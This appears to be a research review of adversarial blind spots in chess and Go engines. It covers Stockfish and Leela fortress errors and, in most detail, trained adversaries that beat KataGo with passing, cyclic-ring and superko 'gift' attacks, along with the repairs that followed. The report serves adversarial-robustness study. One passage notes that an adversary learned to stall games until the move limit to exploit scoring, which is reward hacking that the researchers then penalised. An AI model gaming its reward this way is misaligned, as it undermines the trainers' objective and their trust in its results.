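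In Martan's game from May 2025, a recent version of Stockfish began with a score of 2.76 in its own favour, which was wrong in the same way as Rybka's scores had been. The score had fallen to about 1.0 by move 36 and was 0.00 from move 44. Stockfish never captured anything or moved a pawn to restart the count, and the game ended in a draw on move 49. Rybka might well have given something up before then to avoid the draw. But this was one game from one position, and Stockfish's opponent was another engine, not a person trying to provoke a mistake.

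Later faults involving drawing rules have been much narrower. The Stockfish team's announcement of version 17.1 describes a bug in endgames with few enough pieces for the engine to look up the result in a database. It affected positions that are winning only without the fifty-move rule, so it mattered only in correspondence chess, where the rule does not apply. The team fixed the bug, which was a side effect of an earlier improvement to how Stockfish displays its winning lines.

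In the Lichess thread *Strange evaluation*, a user wrote that Stockfish loses its record of earlier positions when someone analysing a game enters a move that repeats the position for the third time. According to this user, the developers knew of the bug and tried to fix it, but left it in because the fix slightly lowered the engine's Elo rating. Stockfish's acceptance test could plausibly have led to that decision, but the user cited no test or discussion, so the post is weak evidence that it happened.

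### The Penrose position and a varied group of players

In 2017, the Penrose Institute, founded by the physicist Roger Penrose, published a chess position as a challenge to computers. White has only a king and four pawns. Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops, but the queen and rooks are shut in behind pawns, and all three bishops move on dark squares. White can draw by keeping the king on light squares. Engines of the time scored the position as an easy win for Black.

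By the arithmetic given earlier, this fault has practically no effect on Stockfish's results. A player can have three bishops on dark squares only by promoting pawns to bishops, and almost nobody would do that instead of taking a queen. The position is a good test of whether an engine understands fortresses, but fixing the fault would never improve results in Fishtest's usual games. None of the Stockfish announcements for versions 17 to 19 gives a result for the position, so it is uncertain how well recent versions handle it. Because the position is so well known, a correct answer would also be weak evidence that an engine can handle similar but less famous ones.

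In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy and colleagues (2023) at DeepMind used Penrose positions to test whether a group of different AlphaZero players could solve problems that a single player could not. The players shared one network, with an added input specifying which player to use. During training, they earned extra reward for behaving differently from one another. For each problem, the system chose the most promising answer from the group, a step Zahavy and colleagues call sub-additive planning.

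The group solved twice as many of the challenging puzzles as ordinary AlphaZero, including Penrose positions. Any group can solve more than one player simply because it gets more attempts, so Zahavy and colleagues also compared it with a team whose members were more alike. The varied group did better, which suggests that the differences between players helped, not just the number of attempts.

General strength did not suffer. The players came to specialise in different openings, and choosing the best player for each opening gained about 50 Elo over ordinary AlphaZero. This presumably needs more computing, since several players have to examine the same position. The whole group plays, not just a main agent as in AlphaStar's league, so one member's blind spot does less damage if another member recognises the position.

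Zahavy and colleagues tested the group on a fixed set of puzzles and did not train an adversary against it. An attacker might find positions that all the players misjudge, which is quite possible if they share a network and learned mostly from similar games. An attacker could also target the selection step by looking for positions where the player with the wrong answer has the most confidence.

### Leela Chess Zero

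Leela Chess Zero uses AlphaZero's method, so its weaknesses have more in common with those of the Go programs than Stockfish's do. The participant who started the 2024 Lichess thread reported that Leela did not get stuck on the issue 5023 position. However, Leela did misjudge Blass's fortress. Martan ran a 2025 development version on the fortress for almost 16 minutes. After 123 million positions, it still gave Black an advantage of 1.00, the same as after four minutes.

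He thought this was a much better answer than Stockfish's. An extra rook would normally produce a far higher score, so he considered anything short of a clear win for Black a draw in practice. An experienced user can reasonably interpret the score this way, but Leela can't make that adjustment when it chooses between lines. It ranks a fortress scored at −1.00 below an ordinary position scored at −0.50, even though the ordinary position may be lost. Leela did hold the draw in the game, but its score approached zero only in the last few moves before the fifty-move limit.

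The network in this test was apparently a version of BT4, Leela's strongest design at the time. According to the blog post that Matovic quotes in *Lc0 Blog Post* (2024), BT4 is nearly 300 Elo stronger than the best network of the previous type when both choose moves without search. The developers had replaced the older architecture with a transformer, which lets every square exchange information with every other. A large gain in general strength therefore still left an error of about a pawn in a simple blocked position, although nobody in the thread reported how the older network scored it.

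There is no sign of a repair aimed at fortresses. *Lc0 Status Update* (Jung, 2026), an April 2026 repost of an update from the Leela team, describes a possible general remedy, a "blunderbase" of mistakes that the system would analyse automatically and use in training. The idea is similar to the seeded positions that KataGo's developer has used. The team was considering it as one of several options and had not begun work on it.

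The same update shows why a volunteer project can't easily fix weaknesses through new training. The team had tried to continue self-play training from BT4, sometimes after resetting parts of the network, but every attempt only returned to the previous strength. Training had also been subject to interruptions since January, when a storage server went offline during a move. Changing the program that volunteers run at home also takes a lot of coordination, and the last change that required everyone to update was in 2021.

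### Targeted repairs and general progress

Two reported weaknesses in Stockfish got worse as the engine became stronger. The Stockfish team reports that version 17 gained up to 46 Elo over version 16. Yet Blass's position caused trouble in 17 and not in 16, and the stalemate position took more than a hundred times longer in 17.1 than in 16. Some chess weaknesses may still disappear without anyone working on them, because a stronger engine searches deeper or judges better.

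The second, smaller network that Stockfish added in version 16.1 probably explains the stalemate case. According to pb00067, the slowdown began with that version, and how quickly Stockfish solves such positions depends heavily on its network. The team removed the smaller network in version 19 because, according to the Stockfish announcement, it had underperformed in some positions. The announcement does not name them, so it is unclear whether they include positions close to stalemate. Fishtest presumably accepted the smaller network because its benefits in ordinary games outweighed such losses.

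For fortresses, the evidence points to general progress more than to a particular repair. According to the Stockfish 18 announcement, the engine detects stalemates and evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions" because of several search refinements, including one that corrects the network's scores using patterns found during the search. This correction could plausibly help with fortresses, where the network keeps predicting progress that the search never finds. The improvement in stalemate detection, by contrast, probably comes partly from pb00067's targeted repair. The announcement gives no test figures for either claim.

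Stockfish's training could also pass on another engine's errors. The team trains its networks on positions evaluated by Leela, over 100 billion of them for version 18. If Leela scores a type of fortress a pawn too low, Stockfish's network will tend to learn the same mistake, and more of the same data would not correct it. Stockfish's search may still compensate for the error, and nobody has shown that any particular weakness spread this way.

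The usual measurements of progress also reveal little about blind spots. Next Chess Move plays each development version 20,000 times against Stockfish 14. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points per game, the standard error is about 1.5 Elo. The illustrative fault described earlier would change the rating by about one-fortieth of that.

Testing a repair directly would require an attacker that searches the repaired engine for new stalemate tricks, blocked positions or ways to provoke an overambitious sacrifice. Go researchers have trained such adversaries, but there is no sign of a comparable attack on the repaired versions of Stockfish, on Crystal or on recent versions of Leela. Attackers could get access to these engines, but developers mostly test against other engines and lists of known positions, neither of which adapts when a repair succeeds.

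## Repairs to KataGo and the attacks that followed

In 2023 and 2024, researchers attacked three successive KataGo networks that its developer, David Wu, had already repaired. Wu had used the same repair method before these attacks, on an opening that Go programs played badly.

### The flying dagger opening

Mi Yuting's Flying Dagger is a notoriously complicated joseki, an established sequence of moves in one corner of the board. In some variations, a player who misses one unusual move ends up at a disadvantage. Early versions of KataGo misplayed the joseki, so Wu added many of its variations to the training by hand. Tseng and colleagues report that KataGo later started about 14% of its self-play games from custom positions that rarely arise otherwise, partly to improve its play in this opening.

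Wang and colleagues, who discussed KataGo's known weaknesses with Wu, say this one has been solved but that other Go programs still misplay some variations. They give no results for KataGo in the opening before and after the change, so their paper doesn't show how well the repair worked.

A separately trained program provides some indirect evidence that the positions mattered. Tseng and colleagues trained their own Go program by self-play, with a different type of network and without Wu's collection of positions. They paid professionals to play three games against it at 65,536 visits. Yilun Yang, a 7-dan professional, lost his game. Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, played the Flying Dagger in his first game, gained a large early advantage when the program misplayed the opening, and won. The researchers asked him to avoid the opening in the second game, and he lost.

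This was one fast game, and the program differed from KataGo in more than its starting positions. It was trained for 563 GPU-days (a GPU-day is a day of computing on one V100, an Nvidia graphics processor), compared with about 33,500 for the KataGo network of December 2023. Longer training alone might have corrected the fault. Li also had to play accurately for the rest of the game to keep his lead. The opening was therefore a blind spot that a professional could use, but hardly an exploit, since it might have beaten a human opponent too.

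Wu repaired two simpler weaknesses by giving the network extra information. In a ladder, one player threatens to capture on every move and the other can only run, so the chase may cross the whole board before the outcome is clear. KataGo works out ladders with separate hand-written code and feeds the answer to its network. It does the same for liberties, the empty points next to a group of stones, which an opponent must fill to capture the group. Hand-written rules like these require knowing the weakness first. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the two weaknesses they found before they trained programs to look for them.

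### The passing trick

Each adversary began with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. Ordinary search assumes that the opponent chooses moves the same way the searching program does, but the adversary's search took the opponent's replies from KataGo's network. This predicts KataGo accurately when KataGo plays without search, but underestimates KataGo when it does search. A random network would lose every game to a strong opponent, so the researchers started with old, weak KataGo networks and switched to a stronger one whenever the adversary was winning often enough.

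The first adversary beat KataGo without search in the following way:

1. The adversary secures one corner of the board and keeps it free of KataGo's stones.
2. KataGo takes control of most of the rest, but the adversary leaves scattered stones there. Human players would agree that these stones are dead, meaning that their owner can't save them, and would remove them before counting.
3. KataGo passes without having captured them.
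4. The adversary passes too, which ends the game.
5. The scoring rules for computer Go count the board as it stands. The adversary gets points for its corner, while KataGo gets none for empty areas that the adversary's stones also touch.

Even a little search weakened the trick. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary won only 15% of games with its usual search, although it won 88% with a slower version that also simulated KataGo's search. People normally run KataGo with far more than 8 visits, so the trick probably mattered little in practice.

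Wang and colleagues stopped the passing trick with their hand-written rule against early passing. They considered the modified program about as strong as the original, but it won only 461 of 1,000 games against the original at 2,048 visits, a loss of about 27 Elo. If the two were equally strong, chance would rarely produce so low a score. The rule is still the most successful repair in KataGo's history, because the passing trick did not return when the researchers trained a new adversary against the modified program.

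### The cyclic attack

The new adversary instead found the cyclic attack. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of what Wang and colleagues estimated for the KataGo network it attacked. After 220 million training steps, it was winning with a different method, based on large groups with few liberties, which almost never worked when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It then switched to a method based on rings, but it did not start to beat KataGo consistently at that level of search until nearly 500 million steps.

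An expert on the team analysed a typical game, in which KataGo used 1,600 visits:

1. The adversary opens with such poor moves that KataGo puts its own chance of winning above 90% before move 10.
2. From move 20, the adversary builds a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead.
3. KataGo surrounds the group, and its surrounding stones join up into a ring.
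4. From move 74, the adversary slowly encloses the ring from outside. This takes more than 100 moves.
5. At move 189, the adversary closes the ring's last escape. Until then, KataGo could have saved it with a move that someone who had played for a few months might find.
6. The adversary captures the ring, and KataGo can't make up the loss.

In most such games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% until shortly before the end, and often collapses one move before the capture. Wu attributes the error to KataGo miscounting the ring's liberties.

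The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits, where KataGo is far stronger than any human. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at ten million, where KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

More search helps KataGo. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win against an earlier version of the adversary. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But the final adversary set deeper traps. KataGo's last chance came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture in games it lost to the earlier version at 1,600 visits, and 8.4 moves before the capture in games it lost to the final version at ten million visits. In five positions from games lost at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing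 move with a billion visits.

The adversary was otherwise a poor player. Wang and colleagues let the public play it on KGS, an online Go server, and over more than 2,300 games it reached about 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and a co-author of the paper, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone outside the team ran on KGS. He also beat KataGo and another Go program, Leela Zero, at 100,000 visits each. He won one game after giving the KGS bot nine handicap stones (extra stones on the board at the start). A human professional with that advantage would beat practically any opponent.

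Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several programs, including Tencent's closed-source FineArt. People can carry out the attack in many different positions without memorising a sequence of moves, so a repair has to teach KataGo to judge rings in general.

### Seeded rings

Wu began his repair in mid-December 2022. He selected positions by hand from the adversary's games and spent several hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same ring with different numbers of liberties. The contrasts probably mattered, because a network that learned to treat every ring as doomed would misplay the safe ones.

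At first, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from these seeded positions. Wu wrote at the time that "we'll see if that tiny rate has any effect". He later added other kinds of ring that online players had found, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent.

Wang and colleagues also examined how the new training had changed the network internally. They compared pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, which completed a ring in one position and left it broken in the other. In the mid-2022 network, a few of the 256 channels in layer 26 (each channel is a map of the board computed by the layer) responded very differently to the two positions. The seeded training had changed those channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. This suggests that the repair affected the misjudgement itself and did not just train KataGo to avoid forming rings, although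 the comparison covered only a few positions.

The table lists the main results against official networks. The adversary used 600 visits throughout.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022, no seeded rings | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| Mid-2022, no seeded rings | Original cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | Original cyclic | 1 (no search) | 5.9% |
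| May 2023 | Original cyclic | 1,600 | 0% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Continuous cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Continuous cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Continuous cyclic | 4,096 | 3% |
| May 2024 | Gift | 512 | 0% |
| May 2024 | Big cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Big cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |

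### The May 2023 network

After five months of seeded training, KataGo had learned to beat the original adversary. It won 94.1% of 2,000 games without search and all 400 games at 1,600 visits. The 95% upper bound on its loss rate at 1,600 visits is therefore about 0.7%, so the repair clearly worked against the unchanged adversary.

Wang and colleagues then trained the old adversary further, first against an earlier repaired network and then against the May 2023 one. After another 1,155 GPU-days, it won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 games at 100,000. It still won by capturing rings, but in the published sample game the ring had moved from the corner to the middle of one side. The adversary had also become more specialised, and its win rate against the unrepaired network of mid-2022 fell from 97% to 56%.

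The repair had increased the compute needed for the attack. From the slope of the training curve, the researchers guessed that reaching a 90% win rate at 4,096 visits might take about 10,000 GPU-days, more than four times what the original adversary took. They described this as rough eyeballing, and they had stopped the run because of a conference deadline. Later attacks needed much less compute than this guess suggested.

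### The December 2023 network

By December 2023, KataGo had a new network design and had received about 3.3 times as much seeded training as the May network. Tseng and colleagues estimate that it was already superhuman at 64 visits. They attacked it in two ways.

The first attack came from further training of the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network. It was called the continuous adversary because its opponent was repeatedly replaced with KataGo's latest network during training. After 1,098 more GPU-days, it won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

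This adversary almost always built the same shape inside the ring. Tseng and colleagues suspect that seeded training left fewer kinds of ring that worked, which pushed the adversary towards a narrow attack. If so, the repair removed part of the blind spot, but KataGo still lost most games at 4,096 visits because of the part that remained.

For the second attack, the researchers went back to an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to use rings, hoping it would find a different attack. It found the gift attack, which won 91% of games at 512 visits.

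The gift attack relies on a rule against repetition. Sometimes a player can let the opponent capture two stones and then immediately take one back. But under the positional superko rule, no move may recreate an earlier board position, and the adversary arranges its stones so that taking one back would do exactly that. The project page *Positional adversarial training* goes through a game at 512 visits:

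1. By move 24, KataGo puts its chance of winning at 98%.
2. At move 206, it gives away two stones for the first time, without serious consequences.
3. At move 263, the adversary forms an eye, an enclosed empty point, in a group at the top of the board that should be dead. It needs a second eye to make the group safe for good.
4. At move 344, KataGo gives away two more stones next to this group. The adversary takes them, and the superko rule stops KataGo from taking one back.
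5. At move 347, the adversary completes its second eye and saves the whole group.
6. From move 366, the same thing happens on the left side, which decides the game.

KataGo would have gained nothing from these gifts even without the superko rule. The mistake is also surprising because KataGo had trained with the rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves the rule forbids.

The gift attack's win rate fell sharply when KataGo searched with more than 1,024 visits. The adversary had used 600 visits against KataGo's 512, so Tseng and colleagues tested whether this extra search explained its wins. They reduced the adversary's search in the gift attack and in two cyclic attacks on another network. With no search, the three adversaries still won between 13% and 29% of their games.

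The researchers also had to correct a fault in the adversary's training. The adversary had learned to prolong games until they reached the move limit, when the software scored the unfinished board. At one stage, 59% of its training games ended this way. The researchers began to count such games as losses, and later as worse than any ordinary loss, and the stalling stopped.

The gift attack used a different blind spot, so it did not show that seeded rings had failed. Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions, so the weakness predated December 2023. The adversary was highly specialised, however, and won no games against the mid-2022 network even at 4 visits.

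### The May 2024 network

Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024. By May, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. The gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits, which puts an upper bound of about 1.5% on KataGo's loss rate against it. KataGo also improved faster against the continuous adversary than it had against the original adversary after the first repair.

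Tseng and colleagues then trained one more adversary, again starting from the one that had beaten the May 2023 network. This time they needed only 293 more GPU-days. The new adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536, although it had never trained against more than 1,024. They called it the big adversary because it led KataGo into forming a larger, oblong ring. Its win rate was still rising when they stopped training.

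The big adversary also did better than the continuous adversary against the December 2023 network, winning 35% of games at 65,536 visits compared with 27%, after about a quarter as much additional training. Tseng and colleagues attributed the difference to the continuous adversary's long training schedule and to bad luck in settling on a narrow attack that was hard to improve. They did not think the December network was harder to exploit. The amount of training needed for a single attack is therefore an unreliable measure of a repair, because another run might find an attack that needs less.

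The May 2024 network withstood the original gift attack, but the researchers did not report training a new gift adversary against it, so it is unclear whether a variant would still work. The ring repairs also withstood the original attacks, but each then failed against an adapted one.

### How hard the attacks were for a person

Pelrine also learned to play all three of the newer attacks by hand, with varying success. He managed the gift attack only at 1 visit, and several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. The attack works only if KataGo searches the area enough to rate the gift as worthwhile but not enough to find the consequences, and a person can't easily control that across the whole board.

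The continuous attack worked at 512 visits after more than 20 failed attempts. According to *Positional adversarial training*, Pelrine succeeded by combining two threats. His move 277 was a natural threat to cut off some stones attached to the ring, but it also filled one of the ring's liberties. KataGo let him take the stones. It still had one move to save the ring, but played elsewhere.

The big attack was much easier. Pelrine beat KataGo at 4,096 visits on his third attempt by building a large ring and giving his own surrounding groups plenty of liberties. KataGo's last chance came at move 232, and Pelrine captured the ring at move 253.

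All three games were against the December 2023 network, which makes the attacks easier to compare. But the games do not show whether a person could beat the May 2024 network. Pelrine may also have found the big attack easier partly because he had practised on the others. Even so, a skilled human could still win with cyclic attacks after KataGo had been through a year of seeded training.

### Where the rise from 0% to 92% comes from

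Tseng and colleagues report that the original adversary reached 92% after further training, but they do not give the number of visits, and the figure does not match any result in the table above. They also report that the extra training used 8% as much computing as the defence, which helps to identify the network.

By their estimates, the original adversary had cost 2,223 GPU-days and the big adversary 3,671, including everything it was built on. The difference is 1,448. KataGo's official training had cost 23,099 GPU-days just before the seeded rings and 41,511 by May 2024, a difference of 18,412. The ratio is

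1,448 / 18,412 ≈ 7.9%

The same calculation gives 22% for the continuous adversary against the December 2023 network and 41% for the retrained adversary against the May 2023 one, so the 92% most likely refers to the big adversary against the May 2024 network. That adversary won 75% of games at 4,096 visits. KataGo generally loses less often with more search, so the 92% probably comes from a test with fewer visits.

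The 8% compares the attack's computing with all of KataGo's training over 17 months, which took 18,412 GPU-days. Most of that training was ordinary self-play, which made the program stronger in general. If seeded rings took up 0.3% of the training, they used about 55 GPU-days, not counting Wu's own time. On that assumption, the attack used about 26 times as much computing as the repair it defeated.

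### Networks since May 2024

The May 2024 network that Tseng and colleagues tested was not KataGo's strongest at the time. The project had just begun to release larger, stronger networks, but the researchers would have had to merge a newer version of KataGo into their own modified copy to test them. Their results may not apply to the larger networks, although these had learned from the same training programme.

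KataGo's transformer networks followed in the summer of 2026. It is unclear whether anyone has published a test of them against cyclic attacks, and all the win rates above come from earlier networks. The new design alone is not enough reason to assume that the weakness has gone, since a transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained themselves also lost to a cyclic attack. However, they trained it without Wu's seeded positions, so it is a poor guide to how well an official transformer would do.

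As a first check, someone could play the existing big adversary against a 2026 network for a few hundred games at 4,096 visits, or a strong player could try the attack by hand. A loss by the network would show that the blind spot was still there. A long run of wins would show only that the network could withstand a known attack, which KataGo has done in earlier retests.

In July 2026, the Korean professional Shin Jin-seo beat a Go program 2–1 with a two-stone handicap in his favour. The match did not test the cyclic attack. Handicap stones make up for a difference in strength, so a top professional can win with them through ordinary good play. Pelrine's nine-stone game was much stronger evidence of a blind spot, because he gave the program the stones and still won.

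## Experiments on defending Go programs

Wu's seeded positions trained KataGo on the kinds of ring that people had already found. Tseng and colleagues also tested two broader repairs outside KataGo's official training. They trained one program against an attacker that kept changing its attack, and built another with a different type of network. Both still lost to cyclic attacks, although the first program was much harder for new attackers to beat when it searched more.

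### Iterated adversarial training

This method alternates between repair and attack. The researchers began with the KataGo network of mid-2022, which had never trained on seeded rings, and the original cyclic adversary. They then went through nine rounds of two steps each:

1. The victim trains until its win rate against the latest adversary stops rising. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the other 82% against itself.
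2. The adversary trains against a frozen copy of the improved victim. Its training stops when it wins most games at a chosen number of visits or when it reaches a limit on computing.

Because the victim encounters rings while playing whole games, nobody has to collect positions by hand or even know what the blind spot is. Tseng and colleagues note that the victim learns less from each game this way than from well-chosen starting positions. They also devoted a much larger share of the training to attacks than Wu did, because they cared more about resistance to attack than about general strength.

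They chose the 18% after a preliminary experiment. KataGo learns from both players' moves in a self-play game, but only from its own moves in a game against the adversary. A self-play game therefore provides twice as many moves to learn from, and self-play's share of the data is

2 × 0.82 / (2 × 0.82 + 0.18) ≈ 90%

With a share of 80% or less, KataGo often became much weaker at ordinary Go. With 95% or more, it took longer to learn to beat the adversary.

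The researchers applied the stopping rule for the adversary loosely. In the first two rounds, the adversary trained until it faced a victim using 1,024 visits, and in the third until it won 75% of games against a victim using 256. Progress then slowed, and in rounds five to eight the adversary never faced a victim using more than 64 visits. The adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did especially badly against victims using 16 visits or more. Three of the victim's nine repairs, including the last, were therefore responses to weak attacks, and Tseng and colleagues doubt how much the victim learned from them. A team with more computing power might have got better results from the same method.

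### Attacks on the final victim

In each round, the victim soon won more than 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training against, and it also beat all the earlier ones. Its training data included games from every previous round, which probably helped it keep its defences against older attacks. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries played poorly apart from their one trick. In the last round, it stayed at about 97% at 300 visits however long training continued.

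After the ninth repair, the researchers trained the adversary once more, against a victim using up to 512 visits. The adversary won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. The victim needed a larger increase in search to beat this adversary than to beat a copy of itself. The project page *Iterated adversarial training* shows a game at 65,536 visits in which the adversary forms a diamond of four stones by move 39 and lets the victim surround it. The victim completes this ring by move 80. The ring is already lost when the adversary closes the outer circle at move 193, and the adversary captures the ring at move 231.

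The last adversary had trained against every version of the victim, which an outside attacker could not normally do. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained two more adversaries that had access only to the finished program.

One adversary, the atari adversary, is named after the Go term for stones that the opponent can capture on the next move. Its training started from an early version of the original adversary that did not yet use rings, but it learned to use them anyway. It won 81% of games when the victim used 512 visits, a level at which the victim was almost certainly still superhuman, and 4% at 4,096 visits.

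This attack uses bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across a gap of one line. The joint is normally a strong connection because if the opponent plays one of the two points in the gap, the owner can play the other. In the project page's sample game at 512 visits, the victim has built a ring containing several joints by move 102. The adversary encloses it for more than 100 moves, leaving many of its own stones in atari. From move 217, the adversary threatens to split the joints. The victim defends them at moves 218, 220 and 222, but this uses up the ring's liberties, and the adversary captures the whole ring at move 223. The victim could have saved it by capturing some of the adversary's stones in atari.

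The other new adversary started from the original cyclic adversary and won 91% of games at 512 visits but only 5% at 4,096. The researchers called it the stalling adversary because it passes for its first few moves. When the adversary plays Black, the victim could win at once by passing too, because White receives compensation points for moving second. A default setting in KataGo prevents this. Changing the setting defeats the adversary when it plays Black, but Tseng and colleagues expected that an adversary trained without the setting would have found another cyclic attack.

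This repair reaches the third grade on the scale of evidence used for the others, because it passed fixed retests but failed adaptive ones. It still gave real protection against the two new adversaries at 4,096 visits. The last adversary's wins show that a successful attack existed even at 65,536 visits, although an outsider might need much longer to find it.

The atari adversary had stopped improving against opponents playing at high visits, meaning with more search per move. It is hard to predict how much more training it would need to beat them, since the original cyclic adversary had also stalled for a long time before its breakthrough.

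The last adversary also beat the official KataGo network of December 2023, which it had never trained against, in 66% of games at 256 visits and 36% at 4,096. The two programs therefore still shared some of the same weakness, despite the seeded positions and iterated training used to defend them.

The repair also made the program weaker at ordinary Go. Tseng and colleagues estimated that, at 4,096 visits, the final victim was 107 Elo weaker than the network they had started with, which won 66% of the games between the two. The final victim was still far stronger than any human, but anyone using KataGo to analyse normal games would have had a reason to prefer the unrepaired version.

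### A program without convolution

KataGo and the other Go programs known to lose to cyclic attacks probably all used convolutional networks. Each layer of such a network typically computes its result for a point from the points immediately around it, so information about distant stones must pass through many layers. Wu suggested that the network might have learned a local method of judging whether stones are safe that failed on large groups.

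He had good evidence that the ring itself caused the mistake. In the forum thread *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he reported that in many positions KataGo's misjudgement disappeared if he broke the ring, even when the stones inside it remained surrounded. KataGo could also solve other problems involving liberties inside a group when there was no large ring.

A post titled *Natural abstractions are real, but finding them is hard* describes a simple way of counting that would fail like this. The program starts at one stone and adds up the liberties of its neighbours, then of their neighbours, without turning back. The count finishes if the chain has two ends, but in a ring it can return to its starting point and count the same liberties again, so the group looks safer than it is. To avoid this, the program has to remember which stones it has visited, which takes more memory. This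 would explain why KataGo miscounts a ring's liberties, but it is an analogy, and KataGo's network may not count this way.

To test whether convolution caused the blind spot, Tseng and colleagues trained the program that misplayed the Flying Dagger against Ryan Li. It used a vision transformer, a type of network first developed for images. This network divides the board into small patches and lets distant patches exchange information in every layer. The program learned only from its own games, so it could not have picked up the blind spot from KataGo's games.

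The researchers estimated the vision transformer's rating at 3,863 with 32,768 visits and 3,974 with 65,536. The highest rating any human had reached was 3,877. A slightly weaker version reached ninth place on KGS, where, according to the project page *Vision transformer*, it beat several KataGo bots. Top professionals rarely play on KGS, so the ranking is weaker evidence for the estimate than the program's games against professionals.

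The transformer was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack. The original adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits without further training. After 409 more GPU-days of training, the adversary won 78% of games against the transformer at 65,536 visits, although it had trained against no more than 2,048 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at 65,536 visits, and found this the easiest of the attacks he tried in the study.

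For comparison, Tseng and colleagues trained a smaller convolutional program in much the same way. The adversary trained against the transformer also beat this program, so its attack did not depend on anything specific to transformers. Both programs became easier for the original adversary to beat as they grew stronger overall. This happened at a lower level of play for the convolutional program, which might mean that transformers resist the attack slightly better at a given strength.

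The 16-layer transformer was still highly vulnerable on a 13×13 board, which suggests that the problem was not simply having too few layers to analyse a whole 19×19 board. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve it. They also built a ring by hand on an 11×11 board. Black was winning, but at 512 visits the program gave White an average winning chance of 79.9%. When they changed one stone to break the ring, this fell to 1.7%. With 2,048 visits the program judged the intact ring correctly too, so more search could correct the error in this position.

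### A hybrid network

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) described ResTNet, a network that mixes convolutional and transformer blocks. On a 9×9 board, a purely convolutional network won 54.6% of games against a set of KataGo networks, and a pure transformer won 39.9%. The best hybrid, with a transformer block after every two convolutional ones, won 60.8%.

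For the 19×19 board, they trained a similar hybrid and a convolutional network on a million games between strong human players. They tested both on 24 positions containing rings, taken from the original cyclic adversary's games against KataGo. Each network played 720 games against that adversary, 30 from each position.

| Measure | Convolutional network | ResTNet |
|---|---|---|
| Error in judging who will own the stones | 2.58 | 1.07 |
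| Games in which the attack succeeded | 70.4% | 23.9% |

The error is the average squared difference between the network's output, from −1 for White to 1 for Black, and the true owner. A confident mistake scores 4 and an undecided output of 0 scores 1, so an average of 1.07 is not good in itself. A network would score about that if it judged about three-quarters of the stones correctly and was confidently wrong about the rest. That share of mistakes roughly matches the 24% of games the network lost.

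The improvement is large, and ResTNet was also the stronger of the two at ordinary Go. But this was a fixed test, and the adversary had never trained against ResTNet. KataGo's repaired networks did far better against the same adversary before losing to retrained ones. Every game also began with a ring already on the board, so the test did not measure how often the adversary could get ResTNet to form one. Ju and colleagues leave testing other attacks to future work.

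### What the attacks and repairs cost

The table compares the total training of each adversary, including earlier versions it built on, with the total training of its victim. It includes one official KataGo network for comparison.

| Victim | Adversary | Adversary's GPU-days | Share of victim's total | Win rate (victim's visits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2024 | Big cyclic | 3,671 | 9% | 56% (65,536) |
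| Final victim of iterated training | Last adversary | 7,337 | 26% | 42% (65,536) |
| Final victim of iterated training | Atari | 1,401 | 5% | 81% (512) |
| Final victim of iterated training | Stalling | 2,434 | 9% | 91% (512) |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 2,632 | 467% | 78% (65,536) |

The transformer is an exception because its training was so short. Most of the computing used to train its adversary had gone into learning to beat KataGo, and adapting that adversary to the transformer took 73% as much computing as training the transformer.

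Tseng and colleagues conclude that a successful new attack often took only a small share of the computing spent on the victim. They also conclude, in seeming conflict with this, that defending against any fixed attack took little computing compared with finding it. Over the nine rounds, they spent 5,114 GPU-days on training adversaries and 282 on training the victim, or about 18 to 1. In the fifth round, for example, the victim needed 12 GPU-days to learn to beat an adversary that had taken 1,195 to train in the round before.

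Both conclusions are correct because they use different totals for the victim. The final victim's total of 28,296 GPU-days breaks down as follows:

- The original KataGo network took 21,681, which went into playing Go well in general.
- The adversaries it trained against took about 6,330.
- The repairs themselves took 282.

The atari adversary's 1,401 GPU-days are 5% of the total but about five times the cost of all nine repairs.

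The repairs took little computing, but they were possible only because the researchers had already trained the attacks, which took far more. An average round took about 570 GPU-days for the adversary and 31 for the victim, or about 600 together. If each round protects only against the variants found so far, the defender has to keep running rounds, while an attacker needs just one variant that the defender has missed. The computing that went into KataGo's official networks up to May 2024 would be enough for about 69 such rounds. That might suffice if there were a few dozen kinds of ring to learn, but not if there were thousands and the victim had to see an example of each.

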